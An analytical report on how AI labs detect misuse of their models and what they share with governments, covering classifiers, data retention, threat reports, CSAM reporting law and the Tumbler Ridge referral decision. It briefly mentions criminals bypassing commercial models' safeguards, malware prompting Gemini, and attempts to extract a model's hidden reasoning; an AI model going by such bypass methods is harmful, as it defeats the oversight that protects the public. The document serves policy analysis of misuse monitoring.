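# What frontier AI companies should share with governments about the misuse they observe

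## What AI companies see of misuse and whom they can tell

Most people use advanced AI models over the internet. The models run on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can usually check users' questions and the models' answers for crime or breaches of its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) therefore hold evidence that police and intelligence agencies might otherwise get late or never, such as drafts of fraudulent letters, unfinished malware and questions about a planned attack. Observed misuse is the crime or rule-breaking that a lab has detected on its own deployed models.

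Labs decide for themselves what to do about most of the misuse they see. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and some newer laws and codes require them to notify a regulator after certain serious events. Otherwise, a lab may tell the police, warn another company, publish an account of the case, or ban the user and tell nobody. Sharing information early can spare victims and help investigators. It can also expose users who did nothing wrong, and a company may lose customers if it passes on their conversations. What labs should share depends first on what they know, and they know a good deal but with large gaps.

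### How labs detect misuse

Companies first screen for misuse with software. A classifier is a program that assigns text or images to categories, here "harmless" or some type of violation. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its model Claude, each prompted or specially trained to recognise one kind of harm, and several can run at once during a conversation, as Anthropic explained in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless work. When a classifier detects, say, a probable attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or in a narrow set of cases stop the answer altogether. Simpler tools run alongside the classifiers, including hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded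 image with those of known child abuse images, and blocklists, which catch known bad material. Companies also get some leads from outside. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and external notices among the company's methods.

People then review some of what the software flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or send the case for closer review. After banning a user, the company also tries to close that person's other accounts and prevent new ones. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company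 keeps the risk criteria flexible because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing.

Many kinds of misuse are visible only when somebody looks at a whole account, or at several. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, describes a malware family called HONESTCUE that sent a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model, received code in return, and used that code to fetch and run a second piece of malware. The prompt looked innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) accordingly emphasizes "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

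One technique for finding such patterns is hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, and a second pass analyses the summaries together, which can reveal that a few hundred bland social media comments belong to one automated propaganda operation. Anthropic also has investigators who compare an account's activity with ordinary use, check it against outside security reporting, and watch the forums where hackers talk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work a "safety net" for harms that the company's standard detection missed.

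The investigators' next task is attribution, which means judging who is behind an activity and with what confidence. The answer is often partial. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that pushed Chinese propaganda themes. It cites prompts in Simplified Chinese, connections through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and, in one cluster, the vocabulary of China's public security system. This evidence supported the judgement "likely originated in China", but was not enough to name the institution behind the cluster that used that vocabulary.

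According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company detects and investigates misuse, attributes it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves its safeguards, and then, "when relevant", shares the findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public. If the company follows that order strictly, an agency that would have preferred to watch an account first learns of it only after the user has lost access.

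### What labs cannot see

The largest gap in what labs see of misuse comes from zero data retention, a service arrangement they sell under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. Software still screens each request as it arrives, but reviewers have nothing to read afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Your data* page, customers need the company's approval for the arrangement, and approved customers are responsible for their own users' conduct and for any reporting that the law requires.

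In 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. Beginning with Claude Fable 5, the company kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and its help pages told customers that this applied wherever those models were offered. Its reason was that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so software that examines each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the connections between them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

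Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled with the 30-day retention rule. On 19 August OpenAI announced a test of a system called Private Safety Processing, which it said would make retention unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in its headline. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, developed with more than 100 companies. Until it was ready, Anthropic allowed eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, which temporarily reopened for them the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close. The system entered public beta in November.

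Both systems let software look for patterns across related requests without giving the lab access to the stored conversations. These are kept in the customer's own cloud storage or, in an option that OpenAI is developing, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company receives only the category and severity of an alert. It can act on that signal, but its staff cannot read even a flagged conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. The exception is images that may show child abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because of the reporting duty. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer's security team, and Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations.

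This matters for governments as much as for customers, because a lab cannot hand over a conversation it cannot access. An agency that wants the text will have to ask the bank or hospital that holds it, which will often be the first to know that there is anything to ask for.

Intermediaries also hide users. A reseller passes many people's requests to a model through its own accounts, so the lab sees one customer where there may be thousands. Some resellers conceal the arrangement from buyers too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a service for criminals that claimed to run an independent model, relied on commercial models after its operators bypassed their safeguards. Theft has much the same effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's API key, the password-like code with which software identifies itself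 to a model provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the requests appeared to come from the victim. Where customers reach a model through a cloud company, the lab may not run the monitoring. With Anthropic's new system on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models without any provider seeing how they use them. When users combine models from several labs, each lab sees only part of what they do. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation, and that one Chinese operator's own reports described models running on local machines.

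A lab also sees preparation for misuse far better than the results. OpenAI banned a romance scam network that very likely worked from Cambodia. The scammers' messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at once and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Google can see more than most labs because it also tracks attacks across the wider internet. Its researchers saw one group use Gemini to look up account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards send phishing messages to all those accounts, in a campaign that focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

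### Five kinds of information

The table uses an invented case to show what information a lab could share, from least to most sensitive. Over six weeks, a user with nine accounts asks a lab's model for short emails in which a hospital's payroll office asks staff to confirm their bank details. These are phishing emails, meaning messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords. The user pastes in a staff list, asks for a different version for each department, and gets help coding a login page that imitates the hospital's. Investigators notice that the accounts share a payment card, and they ban all nine accounts.

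| Kind of information | In the invented case | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts | The lab banned 1,400 accounts for phishing between April and June | Follow a trend |
| Descriptions of methods | The user had the model write one payroll notice per department and reword any that a spam filter stopped | Warn staff, adjust filters, test other models for the same weakness |
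| Indicators | A web domain one letter away from the hospital's own, the IP address behind the logins, the file signature of the fake page | Block the domain, search past traffic for other victims |
| Identity of the account holder | The name, email address, phone number and payment card on the nine accounts | Open an investigation into a person |
| Content of conversations | Every prompt and answer, with the pasted list of 212 employees | Establish intent, warn each target, bring a prosecution |

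Nobody can identify the user from a count, but a count is also little help in solving the hospital's problem. AI companies already publish some counts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares their safety practices, recorded in November 2025 that Anthropic published the numbers of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and law-enforcement requests.

Of the five, a description of methods probably offers the best balance of usefulness and risk. It need not name anyone and stays useful after the group has moved on, although a very detailed one can teach imitators. Indicators (technical traces that let others recognise the same actor) are more useful immediately but go out of date faster. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware until the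 products no longer recognised it. A file signature from such a group may be out of date before a government has circulated it. Indicators can also be personal, since an IP address can belong to a household or be shared by a hotel's guests.

A lab that shares the account holder's identity singles out a person, who may be the wrong one. In the hospital case, the payment card could be stolen. The account could be stolen too, as happened to the company whose API key was taken.

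Conversations are the strongest evidence of misuse that a company can share, but they also reveal the most about other people. In the Cambodian case, according to OpenAI, individual users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", which would be useful evidence for a prosecutor. The same accounts held status reports that identified each victim. In the invented case, a lab that sends the full logs to the police also sends them information about 212 hospital employees who have done nothing wrong.

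Published reports sometimes go beyond the third row. OpenAI has published scammers' letters with parts blacked out, and Anthropic has published the online aliases of suspected extortionists. Both companies evidently treat an organised criminal's data differently from that of an ordinary user who says something alarming. The hardest cases to judge involve the ordinary user.

### Recipients and routes

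Different bodies can use different rows of the table. Police need a name and, eventually, the conversations. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, can do without both if they have the domain and the file signature, because their task is to warn targets and block attacks. Intelligence agencies may want the indicators to compare with what they know of foreign groups. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test models, are most interested in how the user in the hospital case got the model to cooperate. A regulator wants to know whether the lab's safeguards worked and how often they fail.

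A clearinghouse receives reports from many companies, sorts them and passes them to the right authority, so a lab doesn't have to find out which police force, in which country, covers the hospital. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does this for child protection. Labs can also share information with other companies. The hospital's email provider can stop the messages, and rival labs can look for the same user, who may open an account with one of them after a ban. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information on certain serious threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A lab can also inform the public, but it will publish only what it is willing to let the phishers read.

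Labs pass information to these recipients in four main ways. In a referral, a lab chooses to tell police or another authority about a particular user without being asked. In a government request, an authority asks for or demands data about a user, and the lab responds. In an incident report, a lab informs a regulator after a defined event because a law or code requires it. In a threat report, a lab publishes selected cases of misuse that it has found and stopped.

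All four could apply in the hospital case. The lab could refer the card holder to the police, the police could then formally request the logs, and the lab could describe the scheme in a threat report some months later. The lab would file an incident report only if the events met a legal definition, perhaps because the stolen passwords led to a serious disruption of the hospital. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to file such a report, depending on severity. In China, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, to report users' misuse to the authorities, so much of what an American lab would treat as a voluntary referral is mandatory there.

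Senders of security information often mark it under the Traffic Light Protocol. *System for classifying sensitive information* lists the strictest labels as RED, for named recipients only, and AMBER, for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know. AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients. In the wording reproduced in *Traffic Light Protocol*, GREEN lets recipients inform peers and partner organisations but not post the material publicly, and CLEAR lets them tell anyone.

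Outsiders often cannot tell which route a lab took. Anthropic writes that in each case in its September 2026 report it "shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". That wording does not specify which authority received what, when, or in which cases the company thought sharing inappropriate.

### Threat reports since 2024

Threat reports are the route outsiders know most about, and they are new. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published companion pieces on state-linked hackers who had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described activity that its analysts linked to groups they already knew. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed the accounts, and judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for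 malicious cybersecurity tasks".

OpenAI kept publishing misuse reports every few months. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Google published a long study of the misuse of Gemini in January 2025, and Anthropic published a report on Claude that March. But in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no such report on Meta's frontier AI models, although Meta regularly publishes on influence operations on its social networks. The institute also found no statement from xAI on whether it would publish one.

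In 2026 OpenAI increasingly published reports that each covered a single subject, such as the June report on Chinese influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September) describes an attempt to extract a model's hidden reasoning, probably to train another model. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October) describes invented journalists and a fake think tank. Anthropic's September report, by contrast, covers activity the company disrupted over roughly nine months in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse.

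The findings have become more serious. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no state hackers or propagandists with breakthrough capabilities. Seven months later, Anthropic described the theft of login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours and wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". Better models surely explain part of the change, but it is harder to say how much, because the two companies looked at different models and each picked its own examples.

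The main weakness of threat reports as evidence is that they cover selected cases. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers can learn from them that a kind of misuse happens and how it worked, but not how common it is or what fraction of it the lab catches. The reports also leave out any misuse the lab failed to notice.

A lab may also have its own reasons for publishing a case. The campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report drew little or no observable engagement, and the company placed them in the lowest category on its impact scale. OpenAI says it published them because of their targets, which included American data centres and, in a related network of accounts, OpenAI itself. The operations may well deserve attention, but a public agency that ranked that year's cases by harm to the public would be very unlikely to rank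 them first.

Aggregate counts include the dull cases, but they are biased too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, identifies this bias in the figures of both OpenAI and Anthropic, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations and the criteria for counting may change from one year to the next. A lab that doubles its team of investigators could easily ban more accounts in a year when misuse fell.

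## Child sexual abuse material: reporting under a federal duty

The largest published counts of AI misuse concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers that learn of such material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit with government funding. NCMEC has run the reporting system, the CyberTipline, since 1998, and no other duty to report online misuse has such a long record. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

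### What the law requires

Congress wrote much of the law's current text in the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*. A provider must report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. If the facts only suggest that someone is planning an offence, reporting is optional. The law expressly does not require providers to "search, screen, or scan" for offences.

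Congress widened the duty with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act. Providers must now also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means luring a child into sexual activity. They must keep the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days, so that police have time to ask for them. The maximum fine for a large provider that repeatedly fails to report rose from $300,000 to $1 million.

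A provider has "sole discretion" over what goes into a report, so it can comply while sending almost nothing. The law suggests including details that identify the suspect, a location, the images and the communication that contained them. A full report combines a user's identity with the content of their conversations.

Companies that report get broad protection from lawsuits, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct and actual malice. In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to limit "apparent" offences to unmistakable ones, as some litigants had urged, the law firm ZwillGen explains in *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026). A company can report an image without being certain of the victim's age.

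### From a flagged file to a prison sentence

One prosecution in Washington, D.C. shows how a report gets from a company to the police. In 2020 Stephen Johnson uploaded more than 200 abuse videos to his Google Drive account. That October, Google's hash-matching software flagged some of them and sent 19 reports to NCMEC. No Google employee looked at the files. NCMEC's computers ran some checks and forwarded everything to a police task force in Northern Virginia, which passed the case to the Washington police.

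A detective there read the reports in December. They contained Johnson's email address and account information, the names of about 220 files, and the flagged videos. He opened three or four of the videos to confirm what they were. The police later obtained warrants and searched the account and then Johnson's home. They arrested him in October 2021, a year after Google's software flagged the files. A jury convicted him, and he received 90 months in prison. Judge Pan (2026) upheld the conviction in *United States v. Johnson*.

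NCMEC has to sort millions of reports like these. Its analysts label new files with the type of abuse and the child's estimated age, and software then recognises further copies so that staff can concentrate on new images. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if police can act on it, which usually requires user details, imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if it lacks too much of this information or the image has already circulated widely. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

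NCMEC routes reports by location. About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC has law enforcement partners in 170 countries and territories. American cases go to regional task forces like the one in Virginia. If NCMEC cannot tell where the offence happened, it can only make the report available to federal agencies, and no local force is responsible for it.

### Why companies must report but need not search

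Johnson appealed, arguing that the detective should have obtained a warrant before opening the first videos. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant, and courts can exclude evidence that police gathered without one. The amendment does not restrict private companies, so Google may search its own servers and hand over what it finds. Police may then look at whatever Google has already looked at without a warrant.

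The arrangement fails if the government induces the company to search, because the company then counts as the government's agent. This can happen without an explicit order. *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) describes a Supreme Court case about private railways that tested staff for drugs. Federal rules authorised and strongly encouraged the tests without requiring them, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied.

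Appeals courts have held that a duty to report does not by itself make a provider a government agent, though a duty to search very likely would. If Congress ordered companies to run the scans they now run voluntarily, the searches would be unconstitutional, courts would probably exclude the evidence, and the defendants "would likely go free" (Stanford CIS, 2020). Congress therefore left it to companies to decide whether to search.

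The same rule can restrict a clearinghouse. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent when it opened email attachments that AOL had forwarded. Congress had funded NCMEC, required providers to cooperate with it and given it special permission to view illegal images. NCMEC can still receive reports under the ruling, but its staff may need a warrant to look further into a user's files than the company did.

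Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has examined but no employee has opened. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had matched email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Two more appeals courts have since agreed, most recently in *United States v. Lowers* (Judge Thacker, 2026). Other courts allow police to open a file without a warrant if it exactly matches a known image. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) reasoned that an officer who opens a matched file learns nothing materially new, since a Google employee had once viewed the same image in another user's account.

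The court in Johnson's case did not take a side. Google's video software also flags altered or partial copies, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. They allowed the evidence because the detective had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge who told him he needed no warrant. Courts also allowed the evidence in *Ackerman* and *Lowers*, so the legal dispute has damaged prosecutions less than one might expect.

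The question is harder for AI companies because, when a classifier flags a newly generated image or a typed request, there may be no earlier original that anyone has viewed. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by having an employee examine the material before reporting it. This review takes staff and time, but it also catches mistakes.

### What the counts measure

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have multiplied since 2024. The company sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of that year, according to WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. In the first half of 2025, it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces for the first half of 2026. Government agencies made fewer than 800 requests to OpenAI for user data in the same six months.

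OpenAI's reports grew about 79-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, but the amount of content in them grew only 23-fold. The average fell from more than three pieces of content per report to about one, so part of the increase comes from how OpenAI divides content among reports. OpenAI also had more users, accepted image uploads in more of its products and had expanded its capacity to review flagged material. It files supplemental reports when it learns more about an egregious case, and it may report the same image several times if it appears in several accounts. The total includes requests as well as uploads, so a request can add to it even if the model refused.

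Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. Across all companies, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC says the REPORT Act is exposing a crime that companies did not previously have to report. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures measure neither the prevalence of a crime nor the number of abused children. Abuse involving AI may well have increased, but OpenAI's totals cannot show by how much.

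Report counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by late April 2026. Invoke AI, a much smaller company, sent 2,838 in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 in 2024 and about 1.1 million in 2025, but those reports came from scanning public web data for abuse images before training models on it, not from users' activity.

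The reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images and cited 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of the year. Amazon had filed some 380,000 of these reports, and none of those concerned AI-generated material. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn pointed this out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* after Bloomberg investigated, but a Senate press release had already repeated the error.

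NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page later broke down the 1.5 million AI-related reports from 2025. Just over 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. About 30,000 more involved users who uploaded a file and tried to generate such material with a text prompt, and 145,000 involved people using AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file. In over 133,000 cases, NCMEC could not tell what role AI had played.

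### Reports that police cannot use

Amazon's 1.1 million reports were also useless to investigators. None named a suspect or a location. Amazon (2026) told the Senate that human review had found 99.6% of them to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. Images from the public web have no account holder to name, but Amazon did not supply the web addresses it had until after the review.

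The law encourages this behaviour. A company that fails to report risks a large fine, while one that reports too much in good faith is protected. Companies can also leave out nearly everything that would make a report useful. NCMEC and the police then have to sort through the reports.

xAI did have users to identify, yet NCMEC found more than 90% of its 2025 reports unusable at first because they contained too little about them. The two sides tell the story differently. Fernández (2026), writing for xAI, says that the company promptly arranged a meeting and by 10 January had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. NCMEC's account, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises, is that it met xAI's staff and then had to take the matter to X Corp. before the company sent the missing details.

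Older and larger companies have similar problems. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. Meta (2026), which owns both services, objected to NCMEC's description of its reporting. NCMEC also said that TikTok and Discord routinely sent material unrelated to child exploitation.

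The Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, demanded explanations from eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC wrote that all eight had significantly improved their reports. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and xAI includes the prompts behind generated images where they are relevant. The committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists these new procedures but doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use, and the committee was describing its own success. Still, under public pressure and without a new law, companies took only a few months to fix some faults that NCMEC had complained about for much longer.

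### What could carry over to other misuse

The use of a single recipient would be the easiest feature to copy. Labs would not have to find the right police force, and a body that sees every company's reports can recognise the same material in several of them. Proposals for an AI clearinghouse build on this idea, though *Ackerman* suggests that one created by Congress might face constitutional limits on what it could open. The one-year preservation rule would also be easy to copy.

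Legal protection for companies that report in good faith would also help with other crimes. Labs that tell police about a threat of violence currently work under the Stored Communications Act, which permits some emergency disclosures but does not require them. I would attach conditions to any new protection, such as human review and a minimum set of details, because immunity without them has helped produce the empty reports.

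Other kinds of misuse are harder to define in law as clearly as child sexual abuse material. Possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, so a company seldom has to work out why the user has it, and software can recognise a known image wherever it appears. But a question about a virus or a network weakness may come from a criminal or from someone who works to prevent crime. Park (2025) raises this objection to the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would extend mandatory reporting to drug crimes, which are "highly dependent on context". The bill would also forbid companies from deliberately avoiding knowledge of violations. Park argues that this would push them towards mass automated searches, which would raise the Fourth Amendment problem again.

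NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's CyberTipline reports on enticement and trafficking, and in more than 143,900 of Snapchat's on enticement. In these cases, investigators often need the surrounding chat to understand what happened. Most of the misuse that AI labs see also takes place in conversations, so a broad duty to report it would probably produce many more tips with similar problems.

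## Threats of violence: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies have no comparable federal duty to report users who seem to be planning violence. They judge each case by their own criteria, mostly in private. The decision best documented publicly is OpenAI's choice in June 2025 not to tell the police about a user in British Columbia, who killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

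### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI already knew that someone had used ChatGPT to prepare an attack. On 1 January 2025, a soldier killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven bystanders. Once the police had identified him, an OpenAI investigator looked for his account and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the blast. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Las Vegas police. It later set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts staff to accounts whose activity seems to be growing more dangerous, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

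In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Some employees believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI to alert the Canadian authorities. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, by the legal commentator Giansante, recounts that OpenAI's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning" and that the company concluded the messages fell short. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

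On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, carried out the shooting and then killed herself. Several of the victims were children at a school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. When the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its checks for returning banned users had missed. It passed that account to the police as well.

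Nobody outside the company and the investigation can judge whether the decision in June was reasonable, because the conversations remain secret. But the threshold itself suited the case poorly. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so a reviewer could have understood the messages correctly and still concluded that no violence was imminent. The ban also alerted the user while the police knew nothing about her.

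### How the criteria changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed them. Two days later, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the ministers that the company had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police "several months ago". She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

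OpenAI used to look for credible and imminent *planning*, and it now looks for an imminent and credible *risk*. Reviewers also no longer need to find a target, means and timing in the conversation before they can refer someone. Suppose a user spends three weeks praising school shooters and writing scenes in which he kills his classmates, but never mentions a date, a weapon he owns or the name of his school. Under the old criteria, reviewers would probably have found no plan. Under the new ones, they can consider the whole pattern, consult mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, and call the police.

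OpenAI's referral criteria still include the word "imminent". OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, even though the attack came more than seven months later, so its staff must be reading the word loosely or giving more weight to the other signs. Either way, the published wording is a weak guide to which accounts OpenAI will refer to the police.

It is also unclear when the criteria changed. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about the date. If "several months" before 26 February is accurate, the new criteria were already in force at the time of the shooting. OpenAI could then have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria and referred those that now qualified. O'Leary's letter mentions no such review. A company that lowers its threshold should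 surely reread at least its most serious recent cases, since it has already done most of the work on them.

O'Leary promised other changes, including direct points of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI published its policy for all users, with the same flexible criteria. According to OpenAI, most bans for violence still involve only the company and the user, who can appeal.

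The referral policy covers harm to others. In September 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Under the April policy, OpenAI relies on crisis lines for users at risk of suicide and, in rare cases, alerts the parents of teenagers with linked accounts. In the same policy, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. However, some people at risk of suicide also harm others, and both the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the Las Vegas bomber killed themselves.

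Other technology companies have to make the same judgement. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that his team looks at where a user lives, what they have posted before, including on other platforms, and whether they seem able to carry out the threat. A chatbot company may know less about a user's life than an email provider does, but it often has much longer and franker statements from the user. Tim Marple, who worked at Google and then on OpenAI's investigations team, says a threat is easier to assess in a conversation than in a search query of a few words, but that novelists, people acting out fantasies, and researchers who invent threats to test the chatbot still cause false alarms.

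### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Marple recalled that when he was on the team, its reports to the police mainly concerned child abuse material, which suggests that referrals for violence have become much more common. OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters that could confirm this.

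Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest or a charge, or how many conversations its staff had reviewed to find these cases. OpenAI did not give the number of false alarms either, and may not know it, since police do not always tell a company what became of its tip.

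The New York Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 200 referrals a quarter would be about one for every four million users. That is rare, but to judge whether OpenAI refers too few people or too many, the public would need at least the number of accounts reviewed, the number referred, and any results the police reported.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular figures. In the same post, it announced measures that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end a conversation in which a user fixates on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds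 that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

### What happened to three people after an alert

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as evidence. In one, police accuse a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo of planning to have his eight-year-old son killed to avoid paying child support. They say he used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, wrote that he would hire a gunman, and mentioned attacks on schools, churches and public officials.

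OpenAI sent its information to the FBI, which passed it to a cybercrime unit in Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The unit passed it to the state police, who received it on 16 June 2026. The messages gave 20 June as the date of the crime, and officers arrested the man on 19 June as he left work, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026). He admitted writing to ChatGPT but denied that he intended to kill his son. The police seized his phone to find out whether he had hired anyone.

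The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

This complaint is serious because the replies could show that ChatGPT treated the exchange as fiction, tried to talk him out of it, or encouraged him, and each would change how a court reads his words. OpenAI may have had a good reason for sending so little, since a company that discloses private messages in an emergency should send only what the police need. But Marple says the company was also reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect poorly on its technology, and leaving out the replies protects the company as well as the user. If a lab refers someone because of a conversation, it should send both sides of the relevant passages.

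The case shows both the good and the harm a referral can do. If the man meant what he wrote, the police had three days to save a child and used them well, but if he did not, he lost almost two months of his life over what was only a diary. Even a full transcript might not show whether he meant it, so the evidence from his phone matters more than the chat.

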